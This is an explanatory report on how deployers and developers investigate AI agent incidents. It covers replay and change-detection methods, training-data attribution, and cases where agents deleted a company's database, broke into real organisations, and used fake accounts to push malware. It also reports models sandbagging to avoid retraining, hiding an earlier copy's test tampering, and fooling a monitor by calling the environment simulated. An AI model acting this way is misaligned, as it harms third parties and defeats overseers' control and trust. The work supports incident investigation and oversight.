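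Aditya and Gerson found something similar with DeepSeek R1, which deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would lead to retraining. When they made it clearer that the user did not want the model to fail, the rate fell to 4.2%. o3's rate fell from 31.6% to zero, but they were less confident about the explanation because they could not read its full reasoning.

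Researchers generally regard an ambiguous prompt as a flaw in an experiment. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026) warns that investigations of flawed set-ups often end up explaining the flaw instead of the model's motives. This is less of a problem for a deployer, because if a flaw in its own prompt caused the incident, it can fix the prompt.

### Asking the agent why it did it

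An investigator can ask the agent to explain its action, but the answer is weak evidence. The model generates it as new text after the event, and the wording of the question may influence it as much as what led to the action.

Aditya and Gerson tested this with Kimi K2 Thinking, which cheated in 76.8% of runs of the secret-number task. When they asked it afterwards whether reading the file had been a legitimate solution, it answered yes about 80% of the time. When they asked about the same behaviour in the third person, it never did. A deployer could therefore get opposite answers about the same incident depending on whether the question presents the behaviour as the model's own.

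Explanations given during the task can mislead too. In the investor email experiment, Aditya and Gerson required Kimi K2.5 to justify each edit. In the runs where it disclosed the problem, its justifications cited protecting investors every time, legal compliance in 97% of runs and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had reduced disclosure far more than removing the risk to investors. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it put human rights first, which fits the experimental results much better. A deployer can therefore use an agent's account to choose what to test, but should not treat it as conclusive evidence of why the agent acted.

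The reasoning trace is better evidence because the model writes it before acting. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted tampering with a test. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy as R1 was reasoning, the rate fell to 33.0%, so at least some of that reasoning affected what R1 did. *Model Incrimination*, a related 2026 paper, recommends using the trace to generate hypotheses and then testing them by changing the environment, because the trace does not always reveal the real cause. A deployer who has only a summary of the reasoning can do the same, but will probably start with a poorer list of hypotheses.

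### Testing whether the model has changed

Replays are informative only if the firm is testing the model that was running during the incident, and an unchanged model name does not guarantee this. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's responses worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

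A deployer can look for such changes with a *two-sample test*. Suppose the firm sent the model 25 prompts in January, ten times each, and saved the 250 answers. After the incident, it sends the same prompts again. The answers will vary even if the model hasn't changed, so the firm tests whether the two batches differ more than chance would explain.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an early test for whether a language model has changed, which compares two batches of answers. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text matched. They then added together the average similarity within each of the two batches and subtracted twice the average similarity between the batches. The result should be close to zero if nothing has changed. A deployer can judge whether it is large enough to matter by shuffling the answers between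 the two batches many times and seeing how often chance produces a result as large.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as adding a watermark or compressing the weights to save money. Gao and colleagues then tried it on companies hosting Meta's openly available Llama models in summer 2024. They tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which a host serves a particular model), and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

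Gao and colleagues could compare the Llama endpoints with the original weights. A firm that deploys a closed model doesn't have the weights, so it must compare the model's current answers with ones it saved earlier. If it saved none before the incident, it cannot use this test to find out whether the model changed between the incident and the investigation.

Later tests made regular monitoring very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities, which some hosts return and which show how likely the model was to choose each token. They repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities over time. In laboratory trials this could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and they estimated that hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were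 on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved models with openly available weights. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

A 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used ordinary output to detect model changes, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. They chose prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, since even a tiny change to the model can change which one comes first. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public records confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two endpoints that concealed the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token. Deployers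 may have the same difficulty with other models whose reasoning is hidden.

A host can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined this tactic, along with hosts that recognise test questions and treat them differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test that allows for harmless differences in how hosts run a model, then counts the answers that still look out of place. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that had replaced 10% of answers, but in one setting the test almost never worked. The test also requires the weights of the model the host claims to use, so it cannot be used for closed models.

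Even a clear positive result has limited use in an investigation. Chauvin and colleagues' test cannot distinguish a change of model from a change in the computers that run it. *DiFR* (2025) explains that tests like Gao and colleagues' establish only whether a set of answers is statistically consistent with a particular model. They cannot show which model produced the one response that caused the harm.

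### Proof of which model answered

Model version attestation is meant to identify which version of a model produced a response. The usual design runs the model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of the hardware that can produce a signed statement of what software is running inside it. *KNOX* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the hardware signs a hash of the weights, the input and the output together. With such a signature for the harmful response, the firm could later prove which weights and input had produced it.

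The developer would not have to reveal the weights, because an investigator would only need to check the signature and the hash. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that any change to the configuration would also produce a different statement. That would be a considerable improvement on existing labels such as the "system fingerprint", a code that some hosts attach to responses. The same paper found that different models sometimes shared the same fingerprint.

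A hash of the weights would not be enough, because the surrounding software can also alter the output. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outside observers generally cannot tell which part of the system produced a behaviour. It proposes that an attestation also cover the serving code, the settings for choosing tokens, any rules for steering or filtering the output, and the time.

Customers cannot yet get attestation from the main companies. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service, and that Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI did not offer it through their model interfaces, although both cloud companies sell the underlying technology. The paper rates attestation as feasible in the near term and suggests that companies could meet a legal requirement for it within two or three years. Until then, the deployer has to rely on saved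 samples and the developer's word. Even with attestation, the deployer would not know what caused the behaviour.

### The advisory firm's finding

The firm's results in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scenario are less helpful than the invented figures above. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the firm's finding about the false entry and the policy checks as medium-confidence, but do not attach a probability to that rating. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a large set of real investigations.

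The firm has shown that the entry does not reproduce the bad recommendations by itself, but the entry could still be a root cause in combination with a client's history or a tendency in the model. To test that, the firm would have to rerun the recorded harmful conversations with only the entry replaced and see whether the rate of bad recommendations fell. The policy checks also need to be re-examined, because a check can run exactly as configured and still allow the wrong transfers.

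If neither replacing the entry nor changing anything else in the input made a difference, the firm would have good reason to suspect the model. It still could not tell poisoned training data from an ordinary flaw in training, or rule out a cause it had not thought to test. The firm can fairly claim "medium confidence" in its account of how the recommendations and the transfer passed through its own systems. Its explanation of why the model favoured the fraudulent product is only a suspicion, which it can take to the developer.

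## What only the model's developer can find out

Only the developer has the weights and training records needed to test the advisory firm's suspicion that training made the assistant favour the fraudulent product. It has six main methods for doing so, several of which also require the deployer's record of the conversation.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
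| Reading the full reasoning trace | Stored traces from the incident | The reasoning the model wrote before each action | The trace may omit what actually led to the action |
| Comparing model versions | Old and new weights, and test prompts | The version in which the behaviour first appeared | A new version usually contains several changes |
| Searching training records | Saved outputs and their scores | Earlier cases of the behaviour, and whether training rewarded them | Many behaviours are hard to search for |
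| Tracing behaviour to training examples | Training data and weights | A ranking of examples by estimated influence | The ranking can reflect something other than influence |
| Inspecting activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) | Weights and the recorded input | Internal patterns linked to the behaviour | The patterns do not show where the behaviour came from |
| Retraining with suspect data removed | Training data, code and computing power | A model to compare with the original | Expensive, and results vary between runs |

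Retraining comes closest to the removal test for a root cause, because the developer removes the suspected condition and sees whether the problem recurs. The other methods mostly help the developer decide what to remove.

### Reasoning traces and training records

A developer can read the full reasoning trace and knows whether training could have taught the model to disguise its reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed an error in its *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the process had accidentally scored the reasoning traces of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model that scores better when its reasoning looks acceptable could learn to leave out reasoning that would lower its score. OpenAI said the affected models showed no clear signs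 of this, but an investigator would want to know about the error before relying on their traces.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI used training records to find out why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When the habit got worse with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It then compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs from the same tasks that did not, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy had favoured outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Mentions also rose in responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

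The diagnosis is convincing, but it took months. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, and by the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training. The search was unusually easy because a computer can look for the word "goblin". Advice that steers clients towards a bad investment has no such marker, so to find earlier cases the developer would probably need another model to read the training records and judge each one.

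### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

*Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. A common approach is to calculate how each example would change the weights, then look for examples whose changes would make the harmful output more likely. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) says existing methods are hard to apply to models as large as today's, and proposes using activations instead.

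*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal rewarded a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The attribution methods picked out the rewarded responses more than four times as often as chance would. But a ranking by the size of each training step's adjustment, which took no account of "QZXBT", did as well or better in two of three training runs. When Nautiyal tried to identify individual responses, a fresh sample from the same model could reverse the result.

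The result from retraining was much clearer. In a closely matched set-up, Nautiyal removed the rewarded responses and retrained the model. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen responses made no difference.

A developer should not rely on retraining once, though, because a single retrained model could appear fixed by chance. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Nautiyal's model is small enough that repeating the training takes little compute. For a leading model, the developer would probably have to restart from a checkpoint saved just before the suspect data was introduced, which is much more practical for late fine-tuning than for the earliest stages of training.

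Removing examples can also fail because no small group of them is responsible. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3, a model with openly available training data, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during a stage in which the model learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, yet the researchers found no obvious examples of such behaviour in the data. They then tried an attribution method that had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63% when used to filter out 30,000 examples. Using it to filter out 60,000 did not reduce this sycophancy, and they estimated that more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without affecting it.

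The sycophancy came from how the developers had produced the pairs. In nearly half of them, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on pairs of this kind produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers. An investigator could have found this by experimenting with the training recipe, but not by searching only for bad examples. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion weights, but it suggests that attribution may work better when someone has poisoned the training data than when misalignment arises by accident.

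### Inspecting activations

OpenAI has found reasoning traces useful for understanding its models, but warns that they may not stay useful. Developers can also get evidence from activations, which they often study with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate program that breaks activations down into "features". Many features correspond to a recognisable theme, such as fraud or outrage.

An older approach looks for the features that differ most between a well-behaved version of a model and a badly behaved one. It requires two closely related versions, and the largest differences may be unrelated to the harm. Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed a method at OpenAI that needs only the misbehaving model (*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025). They took a model that gave bad answers on many subjects after training on inaccurate health information, and collected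 35 pairs of harmful and acceptable answers to the same prompts.

The researchers wanted to know how much less likely each harmful answer would become if they removed a given feature. Testing some two million features one at a time would have taken too much computation, so they approximated each feature's effect by taking how far its activity was above average and multiplying that by how sharply a small increase in activity would raise the answer's probability. They then compared the scores for the harmful and acceptable answers, took the top 100 features, and strengthened or suppressed each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

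Many of these features did change it. The one with the largest effect, which they associated with provocative and extreme language, increased misalignment by 53% when they strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved model. The same feature had the largest effect in another experiment, on a model that validated users' beliefs when it should not have. This is good evidence about what happens inside the model when it misbehaves, but it does not identify the training that produced the feature.

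In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) matched harmful features in openly available models against a million web documents of the kind used in early training, and retrieved stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Nautiyal points out that this establishes a correlation, not that the documents caused the misalignment.

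Anthropic has used activations to search the training transcripts of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that an automated system flagged transcripts in which features were unusually active and found episodes of manipulation and security bypass. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words such as "dishonest" as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label is an interpretation, and the feature might respond to the language of wrongdoing rather than to anything like guilt. Its activation is a reason to read the transcript closely, but it does not establish a motive.

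### METR's questions for an investigation

On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test. METR wanted investigators to find out what "motives" led to such behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

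As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, METR's questions about the scope and character of the behaviour were:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did the agent take active steps to deceive people, and did different copies of the model collude?
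- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

Its questions about origin were:

- Did particular reinforcement learning runs strengthen the behaviour?
- Did the behaviour emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably deal with the root causes?

METR said that to answer these questions, independent researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would need complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct the incident, and permission to interview staff. They would also need to run classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR recommended retraining with parts of the data removed. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested starting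 with narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

A deployer could help answer many of the questions about scope, but not the one about reinforcement learning. OpenAI later partly answered that question for the Hugging Face incident, finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR could not test that finding in its brief investigation at OpenAI because the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, as its partner Redwood Research explains.

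OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it held the transcripts and the test environment as well as the models. When a separate company runs the agent, the material on METR's list has to come from both companies.

### When the developer still cannot find the cause

A developer's explanation of an incident can be uncertain even when the developer controls the whole system, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, had noticed a problem by 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

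The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made the effect worse. But OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version was good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible. To find out which change mattered, OpenAI would have needed to train versions without each one, and the post describes no such experiment.

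OpenAI's tests before release had not helped much either. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model.

Anthropic had a different problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure faults overlapped. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted output, and the third interfered with the choice of tokens. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* dates the routing fault to 5 August, when it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which made the fault much worse. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, though the correction did not fully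 reach Amazon Bedrock until 18 September.

The faults affected different models and hardware at different rates. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this produced a mix of reports that did not point to one cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its controls limit how and when engineers can see conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine some of the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults. The controls protect every deployer's customers, so loosening them for all conversations would sacrifice a lot of privacy for faster diagnosis. A deployer can avoid much of the problem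 by submitting the harmful conversation to the developer.

Anthropic again had trouble in spring 2026, when it had to diagnose the three changes that made Claude Code worse, even though it controlled both the model and the scaffold. One change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from its staff. Another change told the model to keep its responses short. Weeks of testing had revealed no harm, but Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the system prompt one by one, and one test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the diagnosis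 possible.

In both of Anthropic's cases, the faults were outside the model's weights, so searching the training data would not have found them. A developer should therefore check its servers and recent software changes before looking for misalignment.

### What the developer does not know about the deployment

The advisory firm's assistant could produce the same tool call for a legitimate transfer and an unauthorised one. The developer may have a copy of that call, but the firm's rules determine whether the client had to approve it, and the firm's software determines whether it went through. The developer may not know that the product is fraudulent or that any client has lost money. Without a complaint from the firm, it has little reason to single out these conversations in its traffic.

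These gaps also limit the internal methods. To compare activations for harmful and harmless answers, the developer needs the original prompt and someone to say which answers were harmful. To search the training records, it needs a precise description of the behaviour. "Recommends a bad product" is too vague if the assistant specifically recommends one fund to clients who have asked for a low-risk investment. Test prompts that leave out the firm's documents and tools may not trigger the behaviour in either version of the model.

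### The developer's finding in the financial case

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scenario, the developer preserves signed copies of the weights and fine-tuning data, then uses training-data attribution to link the bad recommendations to poisoned examples. In its incident report, the firm rates this finding "high confidence", higher than it rates its own account of what happened in deployment.

That rating seems too generous for attribution alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe such methods as indicators, not automatic proof, and warn that the results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The finding is reliable only if the developer kept the right data and is testing the version that ran during the incident. A limited set of examples must also have caused the behaviour, which is plausible if an attacker planted them, and the ranking must reflect their influence rather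 than something like the size of the training step.

The firm also has to trust the developer's choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the conclusion they want and ignore contrary results from other methods. A developer might rather blame an outside attacker than its own reward design. The developer should at least report every method it tried.

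Retraining could justify the higher rating. The developer would go back to the checkpoint before fine-tuning and train several models without the suspect examples, and several more with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead. It would then replay the firm's recorded conversations on all of them. If the bad recommendations became much rarer only in the models trained without the suspect examples, the poisoned data would pass the test for a root cause.

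## Incidents in which one organisation ran the agent and another made the model

Because Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the advisory firm, they could decide what evidence survived. In 2026, several organisations had to investigate real incidents with whatever records they had. During tests by a UK government institute, agents targeted members of the public. A small software company lost its database, and Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies from another firm's test environment.

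### AISI's cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was running agents on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a hidden piece of data. AISI wrote the task and ran the agents, so it was the deployer. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gave the agents access to the open internet to see what they might do in an attacker's position. For the same reason, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with hacking.

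AISI ran the agents 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, it counted 19 actions that went beyond what it had meant to allow.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of a Mythos 5 agent's long attempt to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to real people urging them to run it. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

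The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). The figure of nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave if each agent started afresh. AISI had both models' logs, but OpenAI could not have explained its model's behaviour from its own records alone, because that behaviour depended partly on what a competitor's model had done earlier.

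### How AISI found out and whom it told

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code on GitHub and stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The team might have taken longer to notice the actions if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

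Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had probably noticed already. He warned the project's maintainer that the proposed code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied this and posted a supportive comment from a second account before AISI shut it down. Demir had only black-box access, which was enough to recognise malicious code but would not have shown him which model had written it or who was running the model.

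Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub about the incident and worked with it to remove what the agent had left and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alarm. OpenAI's public account the next day relied on AISI for the facts, including what the agents had permission to do. A developer can see that its model registered an account with an outside service, but only the organisation that designed the test knows whether this was allowed.

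### What AISI could establish about the cause

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Several of the causes AISI has discussed publicly were within its control. It had left internet access open and had not told the agents how they could use it. OpenAI notes that the task prompt did identify the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI had not told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

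AISI had also made a mistake in the task. In a number of runs, the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed for the intended solution. The mistake could still be a root cause if it made the behaviour much more common. The obvious way to check is to compare how often the behaviour occurred in runs with and without the mistake, but AISI's public summary does not give separate rates.

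AISI found it much harder to work out whether the agent knew that its targets were real, and in August it called the evidence mixed. The diagram that Willison reproduces includes reasoning in which the agent planned to post the comment from its second account "a few minutes after my rebuttal" so that it would look independent. This is good evidence that the agent meant to mislead whoever read the comment, but the agent could have made the same plan if it thought those readers were part of a simulation.

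The diagram labels this reasoning "summarised". AISI may have shortened the text to fit, but more likely it had only the summaries that developers give to customers. If so, permission to switch off a developer's filters did not give AISI the full reasoning. A summary can easily omit a sentence about whether a person is real, which in this case could be the most important one.

AISI then rebuilt the situation and experimented on it, which a deployer can do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the evaluation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

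This makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model's answer to a question may not reflect what led it to act. The people in these copies were in fact simulated, so the model was right about them even when its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers, which suggests that the problem is not specific to how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

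Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It covers the transcripts of all nine Mythos 5 runs, one of them in depth. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they could tell they were being tested. AISI can investigate the second explanation by making its simulation more convincing. Testing the training explanation directly requires comparing versions of a model that differ only in their training, and only Anthropic has those.

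### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent made by a company of the same name, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. On 24 April the agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live data its customers depended on, and the backups stored beside it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

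The disruption lasted about 30 hours, and Crane and Railway both later said PocketOS had its data back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Under the usual arrangements, each of the four companies involved would have had different evidence.

| Company | Role | Records it would normally have |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | Its own files and stored credentials, the task it set, and whatever the agent displayed |
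| Cursor | System provider | The scaffold, the system prompt and the requests it sent to the model |
| Railway | Operator of the service the agent called | The deletion request, the credential that came with it and what that credential allowed |
| Anthropic | Developer | The weights and training records, and perhaps a temporary copy of the conversation |

Most of what is publicly known comes from Crane, and press accounts conflict on how the agent got such broad access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS let the agent work with production-level access to Railway. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production, and says the agent deleted the company's production code as well as its database. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy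 used for testing, when it had a problem with a credential. It looked for another and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete stored data.

The root causes depend on which version is true. If PocketOS deliberately gave the agent access to live data, that decision is an obvious root cause. If Crane's version is right, there are at least three others: Railway issued a credential with more power than its purpose required, PocketOS left it where the agent could find it, and the agent used it without asking. Investigators could probably establish which version is true from Railway's log of the request and a dated copy of PocketOS's files, without examining the model.

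Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. The list may help show which rules the agent had received. If those rules were in its context before the deletion, written rules alone were not enough to prevent the deletion. But the list is weak evidence of why the agent deleted anything, as is any explanation an agent gives afterwards.

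A replay would be better evidence. Someone could restart the agent from the moment its credential failed, with and without the stray credential, and compare how often it deleted the data. PocketOS might not have been able to do this alone, because Cursor's software assembled what the model received. Anthropic could have helped only while a copy of the conversation existed, which would have been about a month under its ordinary terms.

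Later evidence about the model comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which mainly concerns other events but includes tests of how models behave when they cannot complete ordinary coding work without crossing a boundary. Opus 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 56% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the tests to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are little evidence of how often it happens in everyday work. They do make it more plausible that PocketOS ran into a general tendency of the model rather than a freak event, which PocketOS could not have learned from one deletion.

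### Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment

The company Irregular tests AI models for security risks on behalf of their developers. When Anthropic used Irregular's environments, the evidence was divided differently from usual. Anthropic had the model, the prompt and the transcripts, while Irregular had built the simulated networks and controlled how they connected to the outside world.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. In a few runs, Claude failed to reach its fictional target, searched more widely and broke into the systems of real organisations.

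| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside party's system |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic will disclose in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its own transcripts, stops its cyber evaluations and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, but manages to reach only two of the three |
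| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR's independent inquiry |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look. Two days after Anthropic told Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about the behaviour of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI therefore probably made this second discovery because it had published the first. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

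### Why nobody noticed for months

Bad runs were very rare. Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and reports that the trouble usually began hundreds of turns into a run. The logs of a hacking test also contain many attacks, most of them permitted, so a program that looks for attacks will flag almost everything.

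Anthropic's own filters also could not tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. When Anthropic later ran its cyber classifiers on the transcripts of the three July incidents, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would have blocked the incidents, but they would also have blocked legitimate tests, which is why evaluators switch them off. To distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, a monitor needs information about which systems the agent is allowed to attack.

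A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested such a monitor on the most serious transcript, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

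Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each environment is sealed and that each task has a solution. It also wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told only that there is no internet has no rule to follow if that turns out to be false.

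### What the environment explained

Irregular could identify one cause that no developer would have found in its model. It had invented a company name for one scenario, and the name happened to match a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI reports that its model made the same kind of mistake in Irregular's environment, and CyberScoop names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved in Irregular's tests. The fact that models from two developers went wrong in the same environment suggests that the environment may be a cause.

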